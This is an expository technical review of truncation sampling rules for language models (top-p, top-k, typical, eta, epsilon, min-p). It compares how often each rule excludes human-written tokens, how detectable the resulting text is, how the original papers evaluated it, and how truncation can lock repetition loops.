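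An error in this setting is a kept set that lacks the correct label, which corresponds to a rule excluding the token a person wrote. Chzhen and colleagues stress that no version of the problem is better than the others in general. Comparing rules by average exclusion and average set size favours epsilon sampling, because its constant probability floor optimises those two quantities. Someone who wanted the same limit on exclusion at every position would prefer top-p.

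### Why low exclusion does not mean better text

The exclusion rate counts the good tokens that a rule removes but not the bad ones that it keeps. Plain sampling, for example, excludes no human tokens, yet truncation was introduced because plain sampling produced incoherent text.

*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister et al., 2023) describes this trade-off as one between recall and precision. Recall, which the exclusion rate measures, is the share of good text that a model can still produce. Precision is the share of its output that is good. Training rewards recall, but someone using the model to write may care more about precision, because a single bad output leaves a lasting impression, while a sentence the model could not have written may go unnoticed. In the paper's experiments, measures that emphasise precision correlated most strongly with MAUVE.

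Average set size is a poor substitute for precision. Set size can matter in classification because, as Lorieul and colleagues point out, each candidate diagnosis may require its own medical tests. A sampler draws only one token, so the number it could have drawn matters less than the chance of drawing a bad one. A kept set of two tokens is riskier than one of 3,000 suitable surnames if one of the two tokens is wrong and has a probability of 0.4.

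The derivation also assumes a calibrated model, and truncating a perfectly calibrated model would have no purpose. The exclusion rate does not measure errors that build up as a model continues its own text, because the context at every position is human writing.

Garcés Arias and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rated the quality of the text their models generated with probability floors, which is the most important gap in their study. They argue that these rules preserve more of the words people use, but warn that ranking rules by quality could give a different order. Their texts were also all in English, came from three genres and were at most 256 tokens long.

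### Which words truncation removes

The rules exclude tokens in content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, more often than tokens in function words. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with three smaller GPT-2 models and 600 texts, using software to label each word's part of speech. With k = 10, top-k excluded 42.4% of tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words. The difference appeared for every model in every genre.

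| Part of speech | Tokens excluded at k = 10 |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | 54.5% |
| Verbs | 52.5% |
| Adjectives | 52.2% |
| Numerals | 47.7% |
| Proper nouns | 35.4% |
| Nouns | 35.2% |
| Subordinating conjunctions (highest of the function words) | 26.0% |
| Particles (lowest of the function words) | 6.7% |

A larger k reduces both rates but increases the imbalance. At k = 50, top-k excluded 24.4% of content-word tokens and 2.7% of function-word tokens. English has few function words, so 50 places are usually enough for the ones that fit, but hundreds of verbs or adjectives may fit.

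These percentages count tokens, and a long word can consist of several. The later pieces of a name are often easy to guess from the first, which may be why proper nouns have a lower rate than verbs. Truncation excluded fewer content words with larger models. In news, the rate fell from 40.5% with the smallest GPT-2 model to 32.5% with the largest of the three.

The test covered only top-k, and the figures may not apply to the other rules. Top-p limits the total probability it removes at each position, but it can still remove every word of a particular kind. If function words held 90% of the probability at some position, top-p at 0.9 could exclude every content word there. A low enough probability floor would keep the more likely content words.

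### Exclusion and the detection of machine text

If a rule removes words that people use, its output may differ from human writing in a way that software can detect. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, describe how this could work. Human text contains occasional improbable words, which appear as sharp dips when a model scores the text token by token. If a share γ of tokens comes from the tail, and their average log-probability is D nats below that of the other tokens, the dips add

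γ(1 − γ)D²

to the variance of the scores. With γ = 0.088 and D = 5, this is 2.0. Text from a truncated model adds almost nothing if the same model does the scoring.

A detector usually has to score text with a different model from the one that generated it. Luo and colleagues tested this by generating text with Llama-2-13B and scoring it with GPT-J-6B. Tokens in human continuations still fell outside GPT-J-6B's nucleus at 0.9 more often than tokens in machine continuations, although the gap was smaller for news. Detection became harder as the k, p or temperature used to generate the text rose.

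Garcés Arias and colleagues tested whether exclusion predicts detection for the rules in their comparison. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2-7B continued all 5,261 prompts under each rule. Simple classifiers then tried to tell the results from human text, using only the text's average log-probability under another model and the variety of its word sequences. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the change in AUC relative to top-p at 0.9 for one of the classifiers, a random forest:

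| Rule | Qwen2-7B: excluded | Qwen2-7B: change in AUC | GPT-2 XL: excluded | GPT-2 XL: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.1% | −0.139 | 6.1% | +0.011 |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | −0.113 | 7.0% | −0.030 |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 6.5% | −0.066 | 9.7% | +0.075 |
| Eta, 0.002 | 6.9% | −0.046 | 8.9% | +0.028 |
| Typical, 0.9 | 9.2% | −0.002 | 9.2% | −0.006 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 9.2% | 0 | 9.2% | 0 |

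For Qwen2-7B, ranking the rules by how often they exclude the word a person wrote gives the same order as ranking them by how detectable their text is. For GPT-2 XL the link is much weaker and depends on the classifier. Epsilon sampling at 0.0003 made GPT-2 XL's text slightly easier to detect with the random forest but harder with logistic regression, where the AUC was 0.105 lower. Typical sampling and top-p were almost indistinguishable with both models, as expected, since they mostly keep the same tokens.

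A rule that excludes fewer human tokens also keeps more of the model's distribution, so its output is closer to plain sampling in every respect. Even the Qwen2-7B result therefore does not show that the missing words are what makes the text identifiable as machine-generated.

In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) provide a case in which how often a rule excludes the word a person wrote does not match how easily its text is detected. They generated text with Llama-3.2-3B under 37 settings, using 2,000 prompts from 11 domains. One of their detectors, Binoculars, compares a text's surprisal with the level expected from a pair of related models. Its AUC was 0.973 for top-p at 0.9, 0.963 for typical sampling at 0.9 and 0.936 for eta sampling at ε = 0.001. With ε = 0.0001, the AUC for eta sampling fell to 0.767. The general order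 is the same as for Qwen2-7B.

Typical sampling does not follow the pattern at low settings. Binoculars detected its text with an AUC of 0.993 at τ = 0.8 but only 0.905 at τ = 0.3. The tokens kept at 0.3 are always a subset of those kept at 0.8, so the lower setting must exclude at least as many human words, yet its text was harder to detect. This is probably because Binoculars flags text that is too predictable, and typical sampling at a low τ removes predictable tokens. Detection by this kind of detector therefore depends more on which words a rule removes than on how many of them people would have used.

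Detectability also depends on the detector's training. Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of text from all their settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on each setting, including eta sampling. Its accuracy fell to 72% on average when the human texts were news articles from a source absent from its training data, so it had partly learned features particular to one collection of human writing.

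Text that evades a detector is not necessarily good. At a temperature of 1.3 without truncation, the detector Binoculars had an AUC of 0.002, so it almost always rated the machine text as more human than the human text. Dubois and colleagues describe the output at such temperatures as nonsensical.

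## Comparisons of the generated text

The papers that introduced nucleus, locally typical and eta sampling each compared text generated with the new rule to text generated with competing rules. They appeared between 2019 and 2022 and used GPT-2 or BART, which are far weaker than current models, so their scores are now of historical interest. Their scoring methods remain relevant because later studies use many of them.

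### Nucleus sampling, 2019

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then measured the perplexity of each set under the same model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so predictable text has a low value. The aim was to match the perplexity of human text rather than minimize it.

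| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | – |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | – |

Self-BLEU measures how much a passage's wording overlaps with other passages from the same method, so a lower value means more variety. Top-p came closest to human text on perplexity and tied with top-k at k = 640 for closest on Self-BLEU.

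The perplexity result is weak evidence for top-p because every method in the comparison has an adjustable setting. Perplexity rises from 10.25 at a temperature of 0.9 to 22.73 at a temperature of 1, so some temperature in between would match the perplexity of human text almost exactly, and some k between 40 and 640 would too. Holtzman and colleagues accept this, but argue that text from temperature and top-k sampling is less coherent at those settings. Perplexity cannot test that claim, so they also used human raters.

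### HUSE and the problem of zero probability

HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation, measures how hard it is to tell machine text from human text. A simple classifier uses how typical human raters found each text and how probable the text is under the model. The score is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The classifier can detect incoherent text from its ratings and text with too little variety from its high probability.

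Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per method. When they first applied HUSE, top-k and top-p scored almost 0, although people favoured their text. The scores were low because truncation gives zero probability to every token outside the kept set. A human passage of 200 tokens almost always contains such a token, so the classifier could identify human text by its zero probability.

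To avoid this, they blended each truncated distribution with the original, weighted at 0.1, and generated the passages for HUSE from the blend. With p = 0.95, the blend draws a token that top-p would exclude about once in 200 tokens, or roughly once per full-length passage. The scores of 0.97 for top-p and 0.94 for top-k are therefore scores for softened versions of these rules.

The gap between those scores is small. If the classifier was tested on 200 human and 200 machine texts, it made only six more mistakes in 400, which could easily be chance. The gap between top-p and top-k at k = 40 is far too large to be chance. Since people rarely used k above 100, the 2019 results favour top-p over top-k as people then used it, but not over top-k with a well-chosen k.

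### How MAUVE works

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021. It needs no human raters and no probabilities from the model under test, so truncation does not cause the problem that it caused for HUSE. MAUVE compares a set of machine texts with a set of human texts in four steps:

1. A language model, such as GPT-2 Large, converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
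2. A clustering algorithm groups similar texts together, human and machine texts alike.
3. The share of human texts in each cluster gives a distribution P, and the share of machine texts gives a distribution Q.
4. The score measures how closely P and Q match.

For the last step, let R = λP + (1 − λ)Q be a mixture of the two distributions. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

(exp(−5 KL(Q, R)), exp(−5 KL(P, R)))

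trace a curve, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the first distribution from the second. MAUVE is the area under this curve, and it equals 1 if P and Q are identical. KL(Q, R) is large when the machine writes kinds of text that people do not, and KL(P, R) is large when it fails to write kinds that people do.

Suppose people write two kinds of text equally often and a machine writes only one of them. Every machine text is then of a kind that people write, but the MAUVE score, which is the area under the curve, is only about 0.28. A set of good texts can thus score low because it lacks variety, and one cannot tell from the score alone whether poor quality or missing variety caused a low score.

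### Locally typical sampling, 2022

Meister and colleagues tested their rule on stories from GPT-2 Large, which they had trained further on story prompts, and on news summaries from BART. For each method and task, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated 200 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. They judged stories on fluency, coherence and interest, and summaries on fluency and relevance. The table gives averages over these criteria for some of the methods. The standard error is 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries.

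| Method | Story rating | Story MAUVE | Summary rating | Summary MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.12 | – | 4.31 | – |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.78 | 4.27 | 0.72 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.96 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.95 | 4.26 | 0.99 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4.09 | 0.95 | 4.26 | 0.90 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.88 | 4.31 | 0.98 |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 0.95 | 4.29 | 0.95 |
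| Beam search, width 5 | – | – | 4.35 | 0.90 |

Typical sampling at τ = 0.2 had the highest story rating, but its lead of 0.02 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.03. For summaries, typical sampling at τ = 0.95 had the highest rating of any sampling method, but beam search was rated slightly higher.

The story ratings give little basis for ranking the sampling methods. Six of the nine settings that Meister and colleagues tested on stories scored higher than the stories people wrote. GPT-2 Large was not a better writer than people, so either the raters missed real differences in quality or the five-point scale did not capture them. Meister and colleagues also note that all the methods scored close to human text, which left little room for differences between the best ones.

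Typical sampling at τ = 0.2 also had the lowest MAUVE score on both tasks. This is compatible with its high story rating, because raters judge one text at a time while MAUVE compares whole sets of texts. At this setting, the rule excludes more than half of the tokens people write, so its stories could differ as a group from human ones even if readers like each one.

Some other figures in these results look wrong. For stories, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gave a perplexity of 25.34 under the generating model, almost the same as the 25.67 for plain sampling. Halving the temperature should make text much more predictable. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, lowering it from 1 to just 0.9 cut perplexity by more than half. For summaries, a temperature of 0.5 even gave a higher perplexity than plain sampling, 7.10 against 6.46.

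Meister and colleagues also measured perplexity under a separate model, but for stories, some unrelated methods have identical values to two decimal places. Plain sampling, top-p at 0.95 and typical sampling at 0.95 all have 11.77, while temperature 0.5 and top-k at k = 30 both have 18.78. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation, and the texts labelled as temperature 0.5 may have come from a different setting. The ratings of the truncation rules could still be correct, but the temperature results are unreliable.

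### Eta sampling, 2022

Hewitt and colleagues compared the rules on four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They prompted each model with the first 35 words of each of 5,000 web documents and had it generate up to 1,024 words. For every rule and model, they chose the setting with the best MAUVE score on one set of documents, then reported the average score of five runs on another set. The scores for plain sampling come from the paper that introduced MAUVE.

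| Rule | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.589 | 0.373 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| Top-p | 0.874 | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Typical | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| Epsilon | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.941 |
| Eta | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.942 |

All four truncation rules scored much higher than plain sampling, and their scores were within 0.014 of each other on each model. Eta sampling scored 0.003 to 0.006 higher than top-p on the three smaller models and 0.002 lower on the largest. When Hewitt and colleagues repeated the earlier paper's top-p test on GPT-2 Large, they got 0.932, compared with 0.936 originally. That difference of 0.004 is about as large as the differences between top-p and eta sampling.

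Typical sampling came last of the four on every model, though by small margins. It was also tried at only four settings (0.2, 0.9, 0.92 and 0.95), while the others were each tried at five. A value between 0.2 and 0.9 might have done better.

The stronger evidence for eta sampling comes from human judges. People find it hard to assess a thousand-word document as a whole, so Hewitt and colleagues showed them only the opening and the last 70 tokens of two documents, and asked which ending more plausibly belonged to the same document as the opening. The texts came from GPT-2 Large and were at least 900 tokens long. The study left out typical sampling because it had not beaten top-p on MAUVE.

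In a first study with 100 judgments per pair, judges preferred eta sampling to top-p by 53 to 39. In a larger study that allowed ties, judges preferred eta sampling 159 times (57% of the judgments that were not ties) and top-p 118 times, with 17 ties (p = 0.0138).

This is the clearest difference between two of the three rules in the papers that introduced them, but only 59 workers took part, so many judgments came from the same people. A test that treats those judgments as independent can make the result look more certain than it is. Human endings beat those from top-p by 56 to 43 and those from eta sampling by 53 to 42, so the two rules did about equally well against human text. The task also measures whether a long document stays on course, which is only one part of good writing. A rule that escapes repetition more often, as eta sampling did in the same paper, would have an advantage.

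### Disagreement about plain sampling

The three evaluations disagree on how much truncation helps. Top-p scored far above plain sampling on HUSE in 2019, and GPT-2 Large's MAUVE score was 0.932 with top-p and 0.845 without truncation. On Meister and colleagues' stories, however, plain sampling and top-p at 0.95 had the same rating and the same MAUVE score.

Errors in Meister and colleagues' temperature results could explain this, but so could the extra training on stories, which may have made that model's tail more reliable for the task. A model's training may affect the result more than the choice between two sensible truncation rules. None of the models evaluated was a general assistant trained to follow instructions.

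Garcés Arias, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decoded*, provide a broader test of plain sampling with newer models. They generated 2.2 million texts with seven open models, from GPT-2 XL to the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2, continuing news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories by 256 tokens. They tried five values of p, seven of k and six temperatures, but neither typical nor eta sampling. These are averages over the models and types of text, with MAUVE on a scale of 100:

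| Method | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE | QText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | −2.74 | 93.28 | 100 | 87.37 |
| Plain sampling | −3.07 | 93.27 | 91.17 | 83.30 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | −2.21 | 87.60 | 90.05 | 85.31 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | −2.05 | 84.09 | 89.18 | 84.50 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | −2.23 | 79.85 | 85.33 | 78.32 |

Plain sampling had the highest MAUVE score of all 60 settings, and a lower p gave a lower score. This agrees with the view in Columbia University's lecture notes that stronger models need less truncation. The shorter texts may also have helped plain sampling, because a model is less likely to go wrong in 256 tokens than in the 1,024 words of Hewitt and colleagues' test.

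QText, the harmonic mean of the other three scores after rescaling, ranks top-p at 0.95 ahead of plain sampling, even though top-p is behind on diversity and MAUVE. Top-p leads because of the third score, coherence, which is the average log-probability of the text under another language model, OPT-2.7B. Truncation raises this average almost by design. Top-p at 0.95 scores higher on coherence than human text, and beam search scores higher still, at −0.55 to −0.72. Judged by distance from the human value of −2.74, plain sampling does better than top-p, with a difference of 0.33 instead of 0.53.

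### Diversity and risk at a single step

Comparisons of generated text depend heavily on the settings chosen for each rule. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz tried to remove this dependence in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (ACL, July 2025). They directly evaluated the sets of tokens that each rule keeps, with every rule tuned to the same level of risk. The January 2025 version of the paper covers top-k, top-p, eta sampling, Mirostat and adaptive decoding, but omits typical sampling and min-p for lack of time and resources.

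The test needs a record of which words can follow a given opening. Zhou and colleagues built one from the sentences of 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles, arranged as a prefix tree. Each path through the tree starts at the beginning of a sentence, and each branch is a word that followed that beginning somewhere in Wikipedia. For a given opening, they ranked the model's candidates by probability and found the smallest number of top candidates, N\*, that included every word on the tree. If a rule keeps N tokens, then

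recall = min(N/N\*, 1) and risk = max(N/N\* − 1, 0).

For example, if N\* is 50, a rule that keeps 25 tokens has a recall of 0.5 and a risk of 0, while a rule that keeps 200 has a recall of 1 and a risk of 3. Zhou and colleagues averaged both measures over 593 openings and adjusted each rule's parameter until its average risk was 1, 5 or 15. At the same average risk, the rule with the higher average recall adapts better to the context.

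An average risk of 15 corresponds most closely to the settings people use. A risk of 1 requires a p between 0.54 and 0.66 for top-p and an ε of 0.075 or more for eta sampling, over 80 times the typical value of 0.0009. The table shows average recall at a risk of 15 for five of the seven models, with the parameter in brackets.

| Model | Top-k | Top-p | Eta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.340 (184) | 0.338 (0.856) | 0.404 (0.001) |
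| Llama-2-70B | 0.375 (174) | 0.468 (0.940) | 0.510 (0.0002) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 (172) | 0.326 (0.855) | 0.373 (0.002) |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.352 (173) | 0.332 (0.871) | 0.398 (0.001) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.366 (183) | 0.456 (0.933) | 0.506 (0.0002) |

Eta sampling had a higher recall than top-p for every model and risk level. One of these 21 comparisons is doubtful, because the figures for eta sampling with Llama-3-70B at a risk of 1 are identical to those for adaptive decoding and look like a copying error. Top-p often did worse than top-k, which does not adapt. Zhou and colleagues recommend adaptive decoding and Mirostat, and place top-p last.

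Eta sampling was less convenient to tune than top-k sampling. The ε that gave a risk of 15 varied tenfold between models, from 0.0002 to 0.002, while k stayed between 172 and 184, so a user who changes models may need to choose ε again.

Zhou and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between a distribution's entropy and the best place to cut it. This is a problem for rules that use entropy to set the cut, such as eta and typical sampling. Eta sampling can still beat top-p despite the weak correlation, because top-p performed poorly on this test for a different reason.

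This is because the test defines risk by the number of surplus tokens, regardless of their probability. If N\* is 10 and a rule keeps 160 tokens, the risk is 15, whether the 150 surplus tokens hold half of the probability or 1% of it. Top-p's very large sets in flat contexts therefore count heavily against it, as they did in the comparison of exclusion rates with average set sizes. To bring the average risk down, p must be low in every context.

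N\* is also a fragile standard. It depends on the single least probable word that Wikipedia contains after an opening, so one unusual sentence can raise it greatly. The tree excludes sentences with proper names, although flat distributions over names are one of the main cases for which Hewitt and colleagues designed eta sampling. The openings are at most a few words long and lack the earlier text that a model would normally have as context.

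### The reanalysis of min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p at ICLR 2025 as a rule that improves both the quality and the diversity of text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the original data and concluded that it did not support this claim. The problems they describe can affect comparisons of any sampling rules.

In the original human study, 53 people scored text from min-p, top-p and plain sampling for quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, and pooled all conditions into one statistical test. Some conditions used top-p with p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and lowered top-p's average.

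Schaeffer and colleagues set those conditions aside and tested min-p against each rival separately, for both scores and all three temperatures. Five of the 12 tests favoured min-p at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant advantage over top-p and only one over plain sampling, which was higher quality at a temperature of 3.

Min-p could still have a small advantage over top-p in some conditions. The correction is strict, and five of the 12 tests passed the uncorrected threshold, whereas about 0.6 would be expected to pass by chance if the rules were equally good. The tests are not independent, though, because they share the same participants. The data do not support the original claim that min-p has a consistent advantage across all settings.

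Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study that used complete stories and more sensible values of p. Min-p led in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3, but its text in those conditions scored lower for both quality and diversity than its text under other settings. This advantage has little value for a user who can choose the temperature, because it appears only where the text is worse.

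The original min-p paper also used a language model to judge creative writing. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p had about twice as many settings to choose from as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. Having more settings raises the chance of getting a high score by luck. Where two scores were available, the paper reported the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p.

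Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by comparing the best result for each rule after testing the same number of settings for each. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from top-p, top-k and plain sampling in this comparison. They used school mathematics problems, so the results are more relevant to the correctness of answers than to the quality of prose.

### Typical and eta sampling on instruction-tuned models

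Few studies have asked people to judge text that the instruction-tuned models most people now use generate with typical or eta sampling. *Decoding Decoded* and *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* test neither rule, and Nguyen and colleagues describe difficulties in running eta sampling. Dubois and colleagues generated text from Llama-3.2-3B with both rules, but they measured how easily software could detect it, not its quality. Claims that one of the three rules produces better prose than the others therefore still rest mainly on experiments with GPT-2.

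The differences should be small for instruction-tuned models. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of a model's output. At low entropy, typical sampling at τ = 0.95 usually matches top-p, and eta sampling matches epsilon sampling. At most positions, the choice is therefore between keeping a set share of the probability mass and applying a constant probability floor.

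When the model is confident, top-p removes more alternatives than a low probability threshold does. But the model would usually sample the top token under either rule, so short answers generated under the two rules would often differ little in quality.

Detecting such a difference would require a large human study. If readers preferred one rule 55% of the time, a study would need about 780 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. If they preferred it 52% of the time, the study would need about 4,900. The larger of Hewitt and colleagues' studies had 294 judgments, including ties.

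## Truncation and repetition loops

The choice of truncation rule usually matters little when one token has most of the probability, but it can matter when a model repeats itself. Each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again, and a rule that keeps only the most probable token can then make it impossible for the model to stop.

### How repetition reinforces itself

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gives the example of a text that keeps repeating the sentence "Answer is A". The probability of *A* after "Answer is" rises from 0.03 to almost 1.

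Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition changes token probabilities in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it sentences repeated 100 times and compared each token's probability from one copy to the next. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable. The probabilities then rose almost steadily until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with than for strings of random tokens, which helps explain why greedy decoding, which favours probable text, is so prone to loops.

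Some copying is useful, since a name that appears once in an article is likely to appear again. But training data also contains plain repetition, and a little of it may be enough to cause the feedback. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write out walks through a graph. Each step either moved towards a goal or returned to the start. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that only circled back to the start, the model's probability of returning rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

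According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), frontier chat models have largely overcome repetition loops, even with greedy decoding, but open reasoning models have not. Using greedy decoding on competition mathematics, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and in 37% of responses from a 32-billion-parameter one.

### When top-p removes the exit

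In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) study when a sampler can still escape a loop, rather than why loops start. As long as a loop continues, the context is known in advance, because it is always the prompt followed by some number of copies of the repeated phrase. One pass of the model over the repeated text therefore gives the probability of continuing the loop at every position.

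Let c(n, i) be the probability, after truncation and renormalisation, that the sampler produces the i-th token of the phrase when n full copies are already in the text. The chance of completing one more copy is

Q(n) = c(n, 1) × c(n, 2) × … × c(n, L),

where L is the number of tokens in the phrase. Starting from k copies, the chance that the loop survives at least m more is

Q(k) × Q(k+1) × … × Q(k+m−1).

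If a model is repeating a six-token phrase and the probability c that each token continues the repetition is 0.98, the chance of ten more copies is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If feedback from the repetition has raised every c to 0.999, the chance is about 94%.

A position is locked if c is exactly 1. Chen and Wang prove that, for p above one half, top-p locks a position exactly when the model gives the loop token a probability of at least p. If it does, every other token has a probability below one half, so the loop token ranks first and reaches p by itself. If the loop token's probability is below p, the nucleus includes at least one other token, either because another token is more probable or because the loop token ranks first but doesn't reach p by itself.

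The condition on p matters because if p = 0.3, and the loop token has probability 0.35 while a rival has 0.60, the nucleus contains only the rival, so the loop ends at once.

A loop is inescapable only if every position in the phrase is locked from then on. If five of six positions are locked and the sixth has a 2% chance of escape per copy, the loop has about a 50% chance of ending within 34 copies.

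Plain sampling never locks a position, because softmax gives every token some probability, but a loop can still continue forever. If the chance of escape is 1/4 during the next copy and halves with each copy after that, the loop has a 58% chance of never ending. Chen and Wang show that this can happen only if the escape chances shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Their definition of escape covers any departure from the exact wording. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) allows for loops that vary slightly, and gives the chance of staying in one under top-p as

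loop mass / (loop mass + escape mass),

where both masses count only tokens inside the nucleus. Suppose the nucleus contains two tokens that continue the loop, at 0.85 and 0.07, and one that leaves it, at 0.03. The chance of staying is then 0.92/0.95, or 97%, although the position is not locked. Making the distribution flatter helps only if it brings more escaping tokens into the nucleus.

### A lower temperature makes locking easier

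Applying a temperature below 1 before top-p raises the probability of a token that is already ahead, so a lower original probability is enough to lock it. In the least favourable case for locking, all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival. Temperature multiplies the log-odds of the loop token, ln(q/(1 − q)), by 1/T, so the token reaches p when

ln(q/(1 − q)) ≥ T ln(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9 and T = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 2.197 = 1.538, which corresponds to q = 0.823. A loop token with q = 0.823 therefore always locks, whereas without the temperature change it would need q = 0.9.

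If the rest of the probability is spread over many tokens, a loop token can start with a much lower probability and still be the only one top-p keeps. Suppose a loop token has probability 0.70 and 300 other tokens share the remaining 0.30 equally. At T = 0.7, the loop token's probability rises to 0.975, so top-p at 0.9 removes every other token. Temperature has this effect only if the software applies it before truncating. Otherwise, the nucleus depends on the original probabilities.

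### Measurements on eleven models

Chen and Wang repeated English and Chinese sentences, along with some hand-written dialogue, list items and code, up to 200 times each. They then computed the continuation probabilities for eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the 150 texts tested on each model were locked at every position in the last ten copies, depending on the model. None were locked under plain sampling. The range was 85% to 100% under min-p with b = 0.1, which locks a position when the loop token is more than ten times as probable as its strongest rival, and 89% to 100% with T = 0.7 applied before top-p at 0.9.

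These percentages describe loops that have already lasted a long time. Most loops may end before they lock, so Chen and Wang also computed the chance, starting from three copies, of staying in the loop until the end of the test:

| Model | Locked in the last ten copies, top-p 0.9 | Chance of lasting to the end from three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 11% |
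| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen 7B | 88% | 0.09% |

Late in a loop, the models look alike, but the risk of getting that far differs by a factor of several hundred.

An unlocked loop can also last a long time. After 200 copies, the median chance of escape per copy under plain sampling was about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. If the chance stayed at 0.016%, the loop would run for another 6,300 copies on average, far beyond most length limits.

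Free generation shows how much of the problem comes from truncation. Chen and Wang gave two models 24 prompts for structured output, such as tables and lists, and counted how many of 360 responses were still looping at the limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings (T = 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| T = 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
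| T = 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation reduced the number of endless loops, and raising the temperature as well reduced it much further on both models. Truncation makes loops permanent in theory, but in practice a low temperature seems to contribute more to them. At T = 1 without truncation, however, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 47% of the items the prompts asked for, down from 66% at the recommended settings, while Qwen3-4B's share rose from 34% to 40%. Repetition penalties are a separate remedy that lowers the scores of tokens or phrases already used, which can allow a different token at a locked position if the penalty keeps growing.

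### Extending the criterion to eta sampling

Chen and Wang did not test eta sampling, but its definition determines when a position is locked. The rule always keeps the top token and removes every other token whose probability is at or below its floor, η. A position is therefore locked exactly when the most probable token other than the loop token has a probability of η or less.

The loop token's own probability matters less than under top-p. These are the results for ε = 0.0009, next to those for top-p at 0.9:

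| Loop token | Other tokens | Top-p | Eta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | strongest rival at 0.01 | locked | open |
| 0.9995 | 0.0005 in total | locked | locked |
| 0.95 | 100 tokens at 0.0005 | locked | locked |
| 0.60 | 4,000 tokens at 0.0001 | open | locked |

In the first row, the entropy is low enough for the floor to stay at 0.0009, so the rival survives and the loop has at least a 1% chance of ending at that token. In the second row, the remaining probability is too small for any rival to reach the floor. The distribution in the last row is heavy-tailed, and there eta sampling removes every rival while top-p keeps at least one. Real loops should look more like the first two rows as the feedback concentrates the distribution.

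With ε = 0.0009, eta sampling always locks a position, leaving the loop token as the only choice, once that token's probability reaches 0.9991, a log-odds of 7.0. Top-p at 0.9 does so at a log-odds of 2.2. Eta sampling therefore lets the loop token become much more probable before removing every alternative, but it can still lock positions. After 200 copies, the typical token's log-odds were above 9.7 in five of the eleven models, so eta sampling at this setting would lock many individual positions. Whether it would lock whole phrases depends on their least certain tokens.

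### An example for typical sampling

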